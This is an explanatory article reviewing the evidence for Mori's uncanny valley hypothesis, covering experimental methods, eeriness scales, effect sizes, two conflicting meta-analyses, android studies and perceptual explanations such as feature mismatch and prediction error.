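# The uncanny valley: what the evidence supports, and what it means for AI avatars, voices and personas

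## Mori's hypothesis and how it is tested

The uncanny valley is the hypothesis that people like artificial figures more as the figures become more humanlike, but find them eerie when they look almost human, and that this eeriness fades only when the likeness is complete. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori (1927–2025), then a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed the idea in 1970. Animators and robot builders later adopted it as a rule of thumb, and psychologists have tested it in dozens of experiments. It is now also relevant to AI assistants, since many speak in a human voice, have a human face or present a humanlike personality.

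"Uncanny valley" can refer to an effect or a curve. The *uncanny valley effect* is a negative reaction, typically eeriness, to something that looks, sounds or acts almost human. The *uncanny valley curve* is Mori's full claim that liking rises with human likeness, falls sharply near the human end of the scale and then rises again. The effect has much better support than the curve, and treating evidence for one as evidence for the other causes a good deal of confusion.

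### The essay and the graph

Mori's essay is short and consists mostly of examples. Its graph, as labeled in the authorized English translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), has human likeness on the horizontal axis and affinity on the vertical axis. "Affinity" translates *shinwakan*, a word Mori coined for the positive response. An earlier translator chose "familiarity", which fits the graph poorly because the valley drops below zero, and nothing can be less familiar than something completely new.

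Mori placed an industrial robot near the origin of his graph. It has an arm but no face or legs, and people feel hardly anything for it. A toy robot with a face, two arms, two legs and a torso is partway up the first hill, because children grow attached to such toys. He put a prosthetic hand near the bottom of the valley. The best models of the time had wrinkles, veins, fingernails and even fingerprints, and at a glance they passed for real. When someone shakes the hand, feels a limp, cold grip and realizes that it is artificial, affinity turns negative. A healthy person is at the second peak.

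The bunraku puppet, a figure about a meter tall from traditional Japanese theater, fits the horizontal axis badly. Mori gave it high affinity, although he acknowledged that its size and skin are less realistic than those of the prosthetic hand. He reasoned that the audience sits at a distance, ignores the puppet's size and takes in its movements as a whole. "Human likeness" in the essay therefore mixes appearance, motion, viewing distance and setting, and experimenters have had to decide which to vary.

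Mori thought that movement steepens every slope of the graph. A switched-off industrial robot is just a greasy machine, but people feel a little affinity for it once its gripper moves like a hand. A prosthetic hand, however, becomes eerier when it moves, and Mori also described a robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, whose smile turned creepy at half speed. He drew death on the same graph as a fall from the second peak into the valley, and guessed that eeriness is part of a self-preservation instinct that protects us from nearby dangers such as corpses. He advised designers to stop at the first peak. People find eyeglasses attractive even though they don't imitate eyeballs, and he thought artificial hands could also be attractive without imitating real ones.

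Mori based none of this on measurements. He told Kageki (2012), in *An Uncanny Mind*, that the valley was "my intuition". He had disliked wax figures since childhood, and the electronic prosthetic hands then in development gave him the same sensation. No robot in 1970 looked human, so he had never seen the machines he was warning about. He also called the idea advice to robot designers more than a scientific statement. Robertson, in *No Place for Robots*, a critical rereading of the Japanese essay, complains that the hypothesis has since acquired an almost "natural-law"-like status.

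### Four claims in one graph

The essay runs together at least four claims. Each could be true while the others are false, and a different result would refute each.

- **Flawed near-human things feel eerie.** This needs no curve at all. The claim fails if viewers rate such things no eerier than real people or plainly artificial figures.
- **Liking dips between two peaks.** The claim fails if liking climbs steadily from machine to human, or climbs and levels off. Two conditions cannot settle it. A dip needs at least three degrees of human likeness, and a fourth if the experiment is also to show the rise toward the first peak.
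- **Movement deepens the dip.** Here the experimenter has to show the same range of figures both still and moving. The claim fails if the drop for near-human figures is no larger in motion. A creepy moving android proves little, since the android may be just as creepy when it stands still.
- **Liking recovers once the thing is indistinguishable from a person.** The claim fails if people still recoil from artificial figures that they cannot tell from real ones.

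Testing the last claim requires an artificial figure that passes for human. Many experiments instead put a photograph of a real person at the human end of the scale, and a high rating there shows only that viewers like real people. Researchers must also decide whether viewers will know the figure is artificial, because Mori's prosthetic hand passed for human at first and became eerie when the person shaking it found out.

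A figure can also be eerier than another and still be better liked. Suppose viewers rate an android as eerier than either a toy robot or a person, but like it more than the toy and less than the person. These ratings fit the eeriness claim but contradict the two-peak claim, because liking rises with human likeness and never dips.

### How experimenters vary human likeness

*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) sorts the field's methods into ten techniques. The table combines these into eight groups and lists the main weakness of each.

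| Method | What viewers see or hear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing robots and characters | Pictures or clips of real robots, androids, film characters and people | The figures also differ in expression, lighting, pose and fame |
| Morphs | A series of blends between two images, such as a robot and a person | Blending leaves visual faults, and results depend on the two end images |
| Distorted faces | Faces with enlarged, shifted or stretched features | The face becomes more abnormal, which is not the same as less human |
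| Swapped features | A face with, say, the eyes of a more artificial face | There is no gradual range, and much hangs on which feature the experimenter picks |
| Degrees of rendering | One character as a cartoon, a simple computer model and a detailed one | Realism and human likeness are different things |
| Altered expression or motion | A smile or a walk that departs from the normal pattern | Edited expressions can contain visual faults, and few studies have altered motion |
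| Altered voices | A distorted voice, or a human face with a synthetic voice | Few studies exist |
| Live encounters | A robot, an android and a person in the same room | Androids are hard to obtain, and the experimenter controls little |

Existing robots and characters are the most common stimuli, used in 114 of the 249 statistical tests that Diel and colleagues collected. They are also the closest to what people encounter in everyday life. But participants may prefer a smiling cartoon to an android with a blank stare under hard lighting for reasons unrelated to human likeness. A few teams reduce this problem by using only frontal or near-frontal faces of adequate resolution, with no other body parts in view.

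Morphing software can produce a blend that is exactly 10%, 20% or 50% human. But blending two faces of different shapes can leave ghosting, a double exposure that shows traces of both images. One early set of morphs included a face with two sets of hair. Mixing the colors also blurs the picture. These faults are worst in the middle of the series, where the software has altered the images most, and a careless experimenter can mistake viewers' reaction to them for an uncanny valley.

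Choosing two similar faces avoids ghosting, but if the artificial face already has human proportions, the series may cover too narrow a range to include the valley. Diel and colleagues noticed that studies which morphed a human face into a matching avatar face tended to find no effect, while studies which morphed robots, animals or cartoons into people tended to find one. They offered two explanations. The valley may depend on disturbed facial proportions, in which case the second group of studies detected a real effect. Or the end images may simply be more attractive than the blends, because designers make robots and dolls to be attractive and people tend to find human faces attractive, but nobody designed the blend halfway between. The choice of end images alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

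A more basic objection from critics is that distorting a face does not vary its human likeness, because a photograph of a man with his eyes moved apart is still a photograph of a man. Diel and colleagues replied that viewers call such faces eerie, and that distorted or oddly rendered cats and other animals provoke a similar response. This is a fair defense of the effect, but it supports Mori's curve less well, because it suggests that the horizontal axis should measure something broader than human likeness, such as distance from what is normal.

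### What experimenters measure

Researchers now measure Mori's single vertical axis in several ways. The most direct is to ask people how eerie something is. In *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, Ho and MacDorman (2017) refined a questionnaire that other teams have borrowed or adapted. They first had 30 people sort 12 characters (five computer animations, five robots and two humans) into their own categories and explain what mattered about each, which supplied new adjectives. Then 1,311 students watched clips of the same characters and rated them. The final version has 18 pairs of opposed adjectives on a seven-point scale: five for humanness, four for attractiveness and nine for eeriness, including plain–weird and bland–uncanny.

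Ho and MacDorman aimed to measure eeriness separately from humanness and attractiveness. In the Godspeed indices, an older and popular set of robot questionnaires, scores for humanlike appearance, lifelikeness and likability had correlations of 0.67 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Because these scores measure nearly the same thing, plotting likability against humanness will probably produce a rising line whether or not the valley exists. In Ho and MacDorman's data, eeriness had a correlation of only 0.04 with humanness and −0.06 with attractiveness.

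The HRI Scale Database's *Uncanny Valley Effect* (2025), an entry in an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, gives the scale 69% for meeting nine of 13 quality criteria. The reviewers call the definition of the effect ambiguous and object that the scale's validity was tested only by correlating its own parts. Several of its word pairs set eeriness against dullness, and one runs from predictable to thrilling, so a character could raise its eeriness score merely by being exciting. More seriously, Diel and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown that any measure can separate uncanny things from things that are simply frightening or disgusting. Their concession carries weight because MacDorman co-wrote both their paper and the scale.

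Many studies ask about warmth or likability instead, with words such as friendly, pleasant and likable. These come closer to Mori's affinity, but low likability is not the same as eeriness. Diel and colleagues give the example of the train conductor in the 2004 computer-animated film *The Polar Express*. A viewer can feel warmly toward the conductor and still find the animation uncanny, which a questionnaire covering only likability would not detect. Conversely, a rude shop assistant may score very low on warmth without being eerie.

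Warmth ratings also shift with clothing, background, story and personality. People tend to rate anything human above anything artificial on almost every pleasant quality, so an android may be rated friendlier than a bare metal robot even if it is eerie. Diel and colleagues therefore recommend questions that name the feeling, with words such as "eerie" or "uncanny", over questions about general liking.

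Indirect measures record people's behavior instead of asking how they feel. Researchers have timed how long people look at a figure, counted how often they cut an encounter short, and recorded how much money they entrust to a robot in an investment game. Looking time can be measured even in infants and monkeys, and behavior is harder than a rating to adjust for the experimenter's benefit. But behavior can be hard to interpret. When one group of researchers let people end their encounters and give a reason, boredom showed a larger effect than unease. In an investment game, a player may hold back money without seeing the robot as someone who could deserve trust.

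### Reading an effect size

Because studies use so many different scales, researchers need a common unit to compare results. Here they usually use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of individual ratings, with a small reduction for small samples. Suppose one group of viewers gives an android an average eeriness of 5 out of 7, another group gives a cartoon robot a 4, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 1.0, and with 20 viewers in each group, the reduction brings *g* to 0.98.

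In most of these experiments, the same people rate both kinds of figure, so *g* compares two sets of ratings rather than two groups of people. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating in one set exceeds about 84% of the ratings in the other at *g* = 1.0, about 75% at *g* = 0.68, and 50% at zero. The 84% is a share of ratings, not the share of people whom the android unsettles. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

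A single *g* compares only two points, so it cannot show a curve. Where a study had three or more conditions, Diel and colleagues therefore tried to calculate one value for the fall into the valley and another for the climb out. For 37% of their effects they could calculate only a combined figure, usually because the original paper omitted the averages and spreads. Separate values matter because a large *g* for the climb alone may mean only that viewers prefer people to androids.

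A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can also help explain why results differ, for instance by comparing studies that used morphs with studies that used distorted faces, but it cannot correct a weakness that all the studies share.

One such weakness is publication bias, the tendency of journals to print studies that find an effect more often than studies that find none. Published small studies tend to exaggerate effects the most, because a small sample reaches statistical significance only when the measured effect is large. Researchers look for the bias by checking whether less precise studies report larger effects. Diel and colleagues found that pattern in their own collection, and dropping the least precise quarter or so of the results lowered the average *g* from about 1.0 to 0.68.

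## Whether the effect and the curve replicate

People find some near-human figures eerie. Researchers have produced the reaction with robots, cartoons, computer-generated faces and animals, and a few teams have repeated it in more than one country. The evidence for Mori's full curve is much weaker. The most careful study in its favor found the valley in a different place from where Mori drew it, and a large collection of ratings of real robots includes hardly any that are humanlike enough to test the curve.

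### The case for a real effect

Diel and colleagues assembled the broadest evidence. In March 2021 they searched three databases for work with "uncanny valley" in its title, abstract or keywords, and included 72 studies that tested for the effect and gave enough detail to calculate its size. Across 247 results, the average effect was large by the usual convention (*g* = 1.01). Its 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 0.80 to 1.22, well above zero.

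The average leaves out two extreme results in the opposite direction. In one, viewers found near-human figures much more familiar than mechanical ones, and in the other, much more alive. Neither result is surprising or has much to do with eeriness, and including both lowers the average only to 0.95.

The effect appears with several different methods, which is more persuasive than its average size. Diel and colleagues found an effect of 1.46 for distorted faces, 1.20 for existing robots and characters, 0.99 for degrees of rendering and 0.94 for morphs. These methods have different faults, so it is hard to think of one mistake that would produce a similar result in all of them. For example, ghosting can spoil a morph but not a photograph of a robot, and fame or an odd expression can spoil a comparison between film characters but not one between two versions of the same face. Four studies used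 animals instead of people, and all 18 of their results were significant, with an average effect of 1.94.

Researchers can bias a study of real robots by choosing robots that favor the result they want. To avoid this, Mathur and Reichling (2016), in *Navigating a social world with robot partners*, collected 80 robot faces through a fixed search procedure. Viewers placed each face on a scale from mechanical to human and rated how likable it was, and the ratings formed a valley. The 80 faces differed in many ways besides human likeness, so Mathur and Reichling also made a controlled series of six faces, which produced a similar valley.

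Mathur and Reichling also measured trust with an investment game. The results were weaker, and they concluded only that the valley "may subtly" affect trust. According to the magazine Discover, the dip in trust vanished when they considered only robots with unemotional faces, and it never appeared in the six-face series. Diel and colleagues also calculated a nonsignificant effect for the money entrusted, so people may still trust a robot with money when they dislike its face.

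Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*, later ran a larger version and preregistered it, publishing their methods and planned analysis before collecting data. They used 182 faces, 122 of robots and 60 of real people. All looked straight ahead with a neutral expression, and the team made sure that no part of the human-likeness scale was nearly empty. At six colleges and universities in the United States, Hungary, the Netherlands and Italy, 358 people rated how human each face looked and, in a separate session, how friendly or creepy it would be to deal with in an everyday situation, such as asking a question at a museum's information desk.

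Likability and human-likeness were both scored from −100 to 100. As faces became less mechanical, likability rose to −18 at a human-likeness score of −81, fell to −67 at a score of −24, then rose to 60 at a score of 93, where faces looked almost perfectly human. The drop of about 49 points is substantial, but the rise after it is more than twice as large.

This is the best evidence for the curve, but it differs from Mori's graph in two ways. People mildly disliked the robots even at the first peak, so following Mori's advice to stop there would not have produced a likable machine. And the low point came at faces that viewers considered more mechanical than human, whereas Mori put it close to the human end.

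The method also warrants caution. The likability scale ran from "unpleasant and creepy" to "friendly and pleasant", so it cannot separate claims about eeriness from claims about liking. Mathur and colleagues had planned to analyze each person's individual ratings, but the relationship was considerably weaker that way, and they switched to averages for each face. They argued that one person's rating of human likeness is noisy and that noise flattens a curve. That argument is sound, but it means the valley describes how faces compare on average better than it describes any one viewer's response. The fitted curve was also a sixth-degree polynomial, which is very flexible and least reliable near the ends of the data, where the first peak lies.

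Asking people to rate how creepy a robot is may also put the idea in their heads. Yamaguchi used reaction times instead in *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces*. In affective priming, one such technique, people classify unpleasant words faster just after seeing a face they dislike. Yamaguchi found a valley with these measures when comparing individual robot faces, so the valley is less likely to be only a product of how researchers word their questions.

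### The case for doubt

The most obvious worry is missing studies. As the previous section described, Diel and colleagues dropped the 66 least precise results, which lowered the average to 0.68. The new confidence interval, 0.51 to 0.85, still excludes zero. But the tendency of less precise studies to report larger effects was only barely no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.051, against the usual cutoff of 0.05), so even 0.68 may be somewhat high.

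The meta-analysis left out 26 of the 98 studies that met its other criteria because the papers gave too little information to calculate an effect size. Most of the missing numbers were for nonsignificant results, which researchers tend to report in less detail than significant ones. Leaving these studies out almost certainly raised the average effect size.

Diel and colleagues replied with a *p*-curve, an analysis of how the significant *p*-values are distributed. If there were no real effect, a significant *p*-value would be as likely to fall between 0.025 and 0.05 as below 0.025. If researchers had kept adjusting their analyses until they reached significance, the values would bunch just under 0.05. Of the 249 results, 213 were significant, and 207 of those were below 0.025. Luck and selective analysis alone are very unlikely to produce this pattern.

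The *p*-curve shows that many of the effects are real, but it indicates little about their size. Because it includes only significant results, it can't show how many failures went unpublished, and Diel and colleagues go too far when they take it to show no sign of publication bias. The method also assumes that results are independent, but their analysis often included several from the same study. More importantly, a real effect may have nothing to do with a valley.

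In an uncanny valley, people like a near-human figure less than a less human one. Suppose viewers rate a mechanical robot 4 out of 7 for liking, an android 4 and a person 6. The gap between the android and the person is large and would replicate easily, but it shows only that viewers prefer the person. It would be just as large if liking had risen steadily from the robot to the person. These ratings contain no valley because the android scored no lower than the robot.

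Diel and colleagues calculated the two sides of the valley separately where they could. On the human side, where ratings climb from the near-human figure to the real person, the effect was 1.34. On the nonhuman side, where ratings drop toward the near-human figure, it was 0.64, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.86. The headline figure of 1.01 therefore depends heavily on comparisons that cannot distinguish a valley from a simple preference for real people. The 0.64 is the better estimate of the drop, though it still includes the small studies that tend to exaggerate effects.

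They argue that the imbalance arose because many researchers measured the wrong thing. Positive ratings, such as likable or pleasant, gave the largest effect on the human side (1.69) and the smallest on the nonhuman side. The general preference for anything more human can hide the drop in such ratings, and negative ratings such as "eerie" detect the effect better. This is a good defense of the uncanny valley effect, but it weakens the case for the curve. Mori's vertical axis is affinity, and if positive feeling hardly falls between the robot and the android, researchers have mostly found a rise in eeriness.

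The estimated effect was also smaller in studies that used standardized images. Studies of existing robots and characters had an average effect of 1.20, but the only three that used standardized images gave *g* = 0.82, with an interval from −0.12 to 1.77. This interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes 1.20. Three studies are too few to show whether the effect disappears under better control.

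Finally, the results varied widely. Only about 1% of the variation came from sampling error, the chance differences that arise from testing a limited number of people. About 60% was between results in the same paper, and the rest was between papers. So the same team could get very different effects by changing the pictures or the questions. An average of 1.01, or of 0.68, is a poor guide to how eerie people will find any particular android.

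### A meta-analysis that found no drop

Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, looked for any study in which people had rated a real robot, in person or in a photograph or video, on the Godspeed scales for human likeness and likability, whether or not the study was about the uncanny valley. They found 49 studies, with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots, and plotted each evaluation as one point on a graph like Mori's.

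They then fitted a cubic curve, which has the form

*L* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*H* + *b*₂*H*² + *b*₃*H*³,

where *L* is likability, *H* is human likeness and the *b*s are numbers estimated from the data. A cubic can change direction twice, which is just enough to rise to a peak, fall into a valley and climb out again. The fitted curve did not do this. Likability rose with human likeness and flattened at about 75% of the way along the human-likeness scale, without ever turning down. Human likeness explained only about 5% of the differences in likability between samples.

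There are almost no data at the level of human likeness where Mori's valley should begin. On a scale from 1 to 5, the plateau starts at about 4, but the most humanlike robot in the collection scored 4.14 and the middle score was 2.61. Averages above 3.5 were almost entirely missing, so even the plateau depends on a handful of ratings. A third of the evaluations were of one model, NAO, a small humanoid that is clearly a robot. Mara and colleagues therefore concluded that their data could neither confirm nor reject a drop for highly humanlike robots.

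That defense works only if the valley is where Mori put it. Mathur and colleagues found the low point at −24 on a scale from −100 to 100, about 38% of the way from mechanical to human. The middle human-likeness score in Mara and colleagues' meta-analysis is in a similar place, about 40% of the way along its scale, yet people liked most of the robots. The two scales are not interchangeable, because Mathur and colleagues had people rate robots in the same series as real humans, which probably made the robots look more mechanical. Still, anyone who cites both studies in support of Mori has to explain why the valley appears in one and not in the other.

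Mara and colleagues also tested whether movement changes the shape of the curve and found that it does not. This is weak evidence against Mori's claim that movement deepens the valley, because their data showed no valley to deepen and only 19 of the results came from robots that stayed still. The people coding the studies also often disagreed about whether a robot had moved. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

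The two meta-analyses seem to contradict each other because they answered different questions. Diel and colleagues asked how much worse people react to a near-human figure than to figures that look less human or more human. They drew on studies designed to find such a difference, most of which included distorted faces, androids, morphs or other stimuli likely to produce it. Mara and colleagues asked how liking changes across the robots that laboratories use, which engineers generally build to be pleasant. They included no real people, so a preference for humans could not inflate their result, and they did not measure eeriness.

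Each approach has a bias that the other largely avoids. Teams looking for an uncanny valley have a reason to publish when they find one, whereas a team testing a robot waiter has little reason to care about the shape of Mori's graph. But the Godspeed scores for human likeness and likability overlap so much that they bias the results toward a rising line, as the previous section noted. The median sample in Mara and colleagues' collection was also small, at 21 people. The results are compatible if a flawed near-human face is eerie but the ordinary robots in most laboratories don't come close to having that effect.

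### Which pictures reproduce the effect

Palomäki, Kunnari and colleagues (2018) wanted uncanny pictures for experiments on decision-making, but the ones they borrowed from an earlier study did not produce the uncanny effect. In *Evaluating the replicability of the uncanny valley effect*, they tested three sets of pictures on 1,343 people. Each participant rated only one picture, so nobody could compare the android with the robot or the human.

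| Pictures | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A computer-generated human, a robot and two morphs between them | 221 and then 172 people at a Finnish library | No consistent effect |
| Photographs of four real robots, one of them known to be uncanny, and a man | 125 people in Finland and 260 online in the United States | The uncanny robot did worse on every rating in both countries |
| Honda's robot Asimo, the film robot Sonny, Sonny blended with George Clooney's face, and a man | 170 people in Finland and 395 online in the United States | The two middle figures were creepier and less likable in both countries |

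The morphs produced some of the expected effect, but inconsistently. In the first experiment, people found them more disgusting and less friendly than the plain robot and human, but neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of ratings tested. In the second, people found the morphs scarier and creepier, and those differences remained significant after correction, but the differences in disgust and friendliness did not reappear. The study that supplied the morphs had shown people the whole series. Seeing a blend next to the robot and the human may make its oddness more obvious, in which case part of the original effect came from the comparison.

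The photographs of real robots were much better at producing the effect, and two groups of people in different countries agreed about them. But Palomäki and colleagues chose the uncanny robot because viewers in an earlier study had found it uncanny, and the Clooney blend because it was known for being creepy. They did not ask anyone how human these pictures looked. Their results show that some near-human pictures are reliably creepy, which is what the effect requires. They provide almost no evidence about the curve, because a robot picked for its creepiness will produce a dip wherever one puts it on the human-likeness axis.

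In *Circling Around the Uncanny Valley*, Lay, Brace and colleagues (2016) warned against circular reasoning. If researchers select figures because they are eerie, they cannot then use that eeriness as evidence that human likeness caused it.

In *Virtual Faces Evoke Only a Weak Uncanny Valley Effect* (2019), Kätsyri, de Gelder and Takala ran three experiments in which they showed people carefully matched versions of faces that ranged from artificial to realistic. Any valley was weak. Overall, people responded more positively as the faces became more human, a pattern the team called an "uncanny slope". This fits an earlier literature survey, *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (2015), which found plenty of support for a steady rise and little for a dip.

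Diel and colleagues object that a series of closely matched faces may be too narrow to include the valley, and that objection applies here too. Kätsyri and colleagues had anticipated something like this and widened the range by including painted faces as well as computer-generated ones. Painted faces still have human proportions, so the objection partly holds. Even so, if faces can range from paintings to photographs without producing much of a valley, realism alone is not what makes near-human faces eerie.

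### Meeting an android in person

Nearly all of this evidence comes from pictures and clips. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *My Robotic Doppelgänger*, instead put people in a room with an android. Team member Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist, had built a robotic copy of himself called Geminoid HI-1. Each of 32 Japanese students met Ishiguro, the copy, and the copy wearing a visor with lights that was supposed to make it look less human. In each meeting, which took about five minutes, the student sat a meter away and answered one simple question, such as which university they attended.

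The students rated Ishiguro as more human than his copies, but they did not like him significantly more or find the copies significantly eerier. It also made no significant difference whether the android moved its head and body or only blinked and moved its lips. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the uncanny valley should no longer hold back the development of realistic androids.

Their experiment is too small to support that. With 16 people in each movement group, it had a good chance of detecting only a large difference, of about one standard deviation or more. When the team analyzed only each student's first meeting, even the ratings of human likeness no longer differed significantly. The experiment also could not have revealed a dip, because the visor failed to make the android look less human and there was no plainly mechanical robot. Bartneck and colleagues also suspected that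 the students judged Ishiguro by the standard for people and the android by the standard for robots, so the android may have been rated as very likable *for a robot*. The result is still some evidence against a strong and universal revulsion, which would probably have shown up even in 32 people.

Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015), in *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, asked whether eeriness lasts. They had 58 people meet either a later version of the android copy of Ishiguro or Robovie R2, a machine-like robot with a head and arms. To make sure the android was uncanny, they gave it jerky movements and a synthetic, childlike voice. Each participant tried three times to persuade the robot to give them a job. The robot was friendly to half of the participants and unfriendly to the rest.

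Eeriness declined over the meetings for both the android and the machine-like robot, whether or not the robot was pleasant. But liking depended mainly on how the robot treated the person, especially when the robot looked like a machine. This is further evidence that eeriness and liking are separate reactions.

It is less clear that the uncanny valley effect itself wears off. Eeriness fell for both robots, so people may have become used to talking to a robot, or to answering the same questions about it. The experiment had no group that filled in the questionnaires but skipped the meetings, so these possibilities are hard to tell apart. It also covered only three meetings, very few compared with daily use. Still, most studies in the meta-analyses recorded first impressions, and there is little reason to assume that those are permanent.

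### Where the four claims stand

The claim that flawed near-human things feel eerie is well supported. The reaction appears with several methods that have different flaws, and the better photographs produced it in both Finland and the United States. The average effect is probably medium, closer to 0.6 or 0.7 than to 1.0, and it varies widely between figures. The evidence does not suggest that every near-human figure is eerie.

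The evidence is mixed on whether liking dips between two peaks as human likeness increases. Mathur and colleagues found a dip using many faces and a preregistered design, but they measured liking and creepiness on one scale, and the same lead researchers ran both the original study and its larger follow-up. Mara and colleagues found no dip among existing robots, and Kätsyri and colleagues found little sign of one in matched faces. A dip probably exists in some collections of faces, but there is no good reason to treat it as a general law about human likeness.

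The claim that **movement deepens the dip** has almost no support. Diel and colleagues found that unnatural movement can itself be eerie, but that is a different claim. There is also some contrary evidence. Złotowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Piwek and others in which realistic motion made characters more acceptable, especially those in the deepest part of the valley.

These studies mostly don't test whether liking recovers once an artificial figure is indistinguishable from a person. Mathur and colleagues, like many others, used photographs of real people for the human end of their scale instead of artificial figures that pass for human.

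To settle the question, a study would need at least a hundred artificial figures, spread evenly from clearly mechanical to indistinguishable from a person. Researchers would have to choose the figures by a fixed rule, without knowing how eerie they are, and present them all with the same framing, lighting and expression. The number of figures matters more than the number of viewers, because more ratings of the same few figures can't show whether the result holds for others.

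Lay and colleagues recommend measuring human likeness, eeriness and emotional response separately. Having different people provide each rating would be better still, because one viewer's general enthusiasm for robots could not make the scores correlate. A good study would also show every figure both still and moving. It would preregister two separate tests, one for a fall in liking before the human end of the scale and one for a later rise, instead of fitting a flexible curve and inspecting its shape. If eeriness peaked near the human end while liking kept rising, the results would support the effect but not Mori's curve.

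## The perceptual explanations: mismatched features and hard-to-classify faces

Some near-human figures are eerie and others are not, so an explanation of the uncanny valley effect has to account for the difference. Two of the main explanations concern perception alone. The mismatch account attributes eeriness to features that conflict with each other, such as lifelike eyes in a plastic face, or that are far from normal, such as human eyes that are much too large. The classification account attributes it to difficulty in deciding whether something is human or artificial.

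An android with realistic skin and glassy eyes could be eerie because its features conflict or because viewers are unsure what it is. Other cases distinguish the two explanations.

| What people see | Mismatch account | Classification account |
|---|---|---|
| Human eyes in an obviously artificial face | Eerie, because the eyes and the face conflict | Not eerie, because nobody doubts that the face is artificial |
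| A face whose features are all exactly halfway between artificial and human | Not eerie, because nothing conflicts | Eerie, because viewers can't tell what it is |
| A real person's face, edited to make the eyes far too big | Eerie, because the eyes are abnormal | Eerie only if viewers begin to doubt that it is human |
| A drawing that could be a duck or a rabbit | No particular reaction | Disliked, if ambiguity is unpleasant in any kind of picture |

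The accounts also differ on where the low point should fall in a series of faces from artificial to human. If classification is the problem, the low point should fall at the category boundary, where viewers are equally likely to answer "human" and "artificial". If mismatch is the problem, the low point can fall anywhere, including among faces that everyone recognizes as human.

It is very hard to make a face that is halfway between artificial and human in every feature. *Familiar faces rendered strange* (Chattopadhyay and MacDorman, 2016) assumes that any computer model people can tell from reality is inconsistent in its realism, because some features are harder to make realistic than others. This assumption is reasonable, but it lets a defender of the mismatch account find a conflict in any computer-generated face that turns out to be eerie. Experimenters can test the account only by creating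 the conflict on purpose.

### Two kinds of wrong feature

*A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, by Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, separates two ideas that earlier researchers had treated as one. The first is inconsistent realism, or perceptual mismatch in the strict sense, where some features look human and others look artificial. This mismatch should be eerie whether artificial eyes are in a human face or human eyes are in an artificial one.

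The other idea is atypicality, which means that a feature is far from normal for its kind. Huge eyes are atypical even if they are drawn realistically. If this idea is right, they should be disturbing in a realistic face but acceptable in a cartoon. This is probably because people have seen thousands of human faces and know how much they vary, but have no such firm standard for cartoons.

Kätsyri and colleagues found support for inconsistent realism in all four studies that tested it and for atypicality in three of four. Only one of eight studies supported a dip from human likeness alone, so they concluded that the valley exists under specific conditions, including mismatched features.

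This evidence is weaker than the number of positive results suggests. Kätsyri and colleagues counted significant results instead of averaging effect sizes. Of the four studies of inconsistent realism, one used only one robot and one person, each with a matching and a mismatched voice. Another presented people with the idea of a machine that could feel, which has little to do with perception. The other two also produced two of the three positive results for atypicality, so much of the support for both explanations comes from the same two studies.

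A 2007 study by Seyama and Nagayama used series of faces that ran from artificial ones, such as dolls, to real people. When they changed the whole face together, no valley appeared. When they changed the eyes and the rest of the face separately, viewers reacted worst when the two differed most in realism. They also enlarged the eyes, which viewers found most unpleasant in the fully human faces, as the atypicality hypothesis predicts.

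The other is a 2009 study by MacDorman, Green, Ho and Koch, who varied the detail of the skin texture and geometry in a digital model of a person. Eeriness fell steadily as the face became more realistic, with no valley. But enlarging the eyes by 50% made a realistic version eerier than a less realistic one, and extreme facial proportions were eeriest when the face was close to human. Viewers also agreed more about which proportions looked best when the skin was more realistic. This agreement helps to explain why distortions looked eerier on realistic faces, since people who share a precise idea of how a face should look will notice when it looks wrong. However, Burleigh, Schoenherr and Lacroix pointed out in *Does the uncanny valley exist?* (2013) that every face came from one model, whose peculiarities may have affected the results.

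Burleigh and colleagues ran the study that failed to support atypicality. They took two digital faces, varied the skin in seven steps from plain gray to realistic, and gradually rolled back the left eye. Rolling back the eye made the faces eerier, but no more so when the skin was realistic. Kätsyri and colleagues suggest that a rolled-back eye may be disturbing in any face, however artificial. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. Unless researchers can say in advance which abnormal features will be eerier on more realistic faces, the atypicality hypothesis will be hard to refute.

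### When looks and movement disagree

A figure's appearance can also conflict with its movement, as when it looks human but moves like a machine. Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues, in *The thing that should not be* (2012), studied this with Repliee Q2, a Japanese android modeled on a real woman. They filmed the android performing eight actions, including drinking from a cup and waving. They then removed or covered its skin and hair to expose the metal and wiring, and filmed it making the same movements. They also filmed the woman herself performing the actions. Appearance and movement matched in the woman and the stripped robot, but the intact android looked human and moved mechanically.

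Twenty adults watched the clips in a brain scanner, and the team analyzed data from 19 of them. They measured repetition suppression. A brain area usually responds less to something it has just processed, so the size of the drop indicates how much that area was involved. The team was especially interested in the anterior intraparietal sulcus, which connects the visual and motor parts of the network for perceiving actions. On the left, the drop was 0.81% of the signal for the android, 0.30% for the stripped robot and 0.42% for the woman. On the right, the drops were 0.93%, 0.22% and 0.39%, respectively.

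Saygin and colleagues explain this with *prediction error*, the difference between the signals the brain predicts and those it receives. According to predictive coding theory, the brain continually makes such predictions and tries to reduce the error by revising them. After a lifetime of watching people, viewers expect a human-looking body to move smoothly, so the android's stiff movements produce a large error. The stripped robot's identical movements produce a small one because people expect machines to move that way. When the same clip plays again, the android's movement is no longer unexpected, and the response drops sharply.

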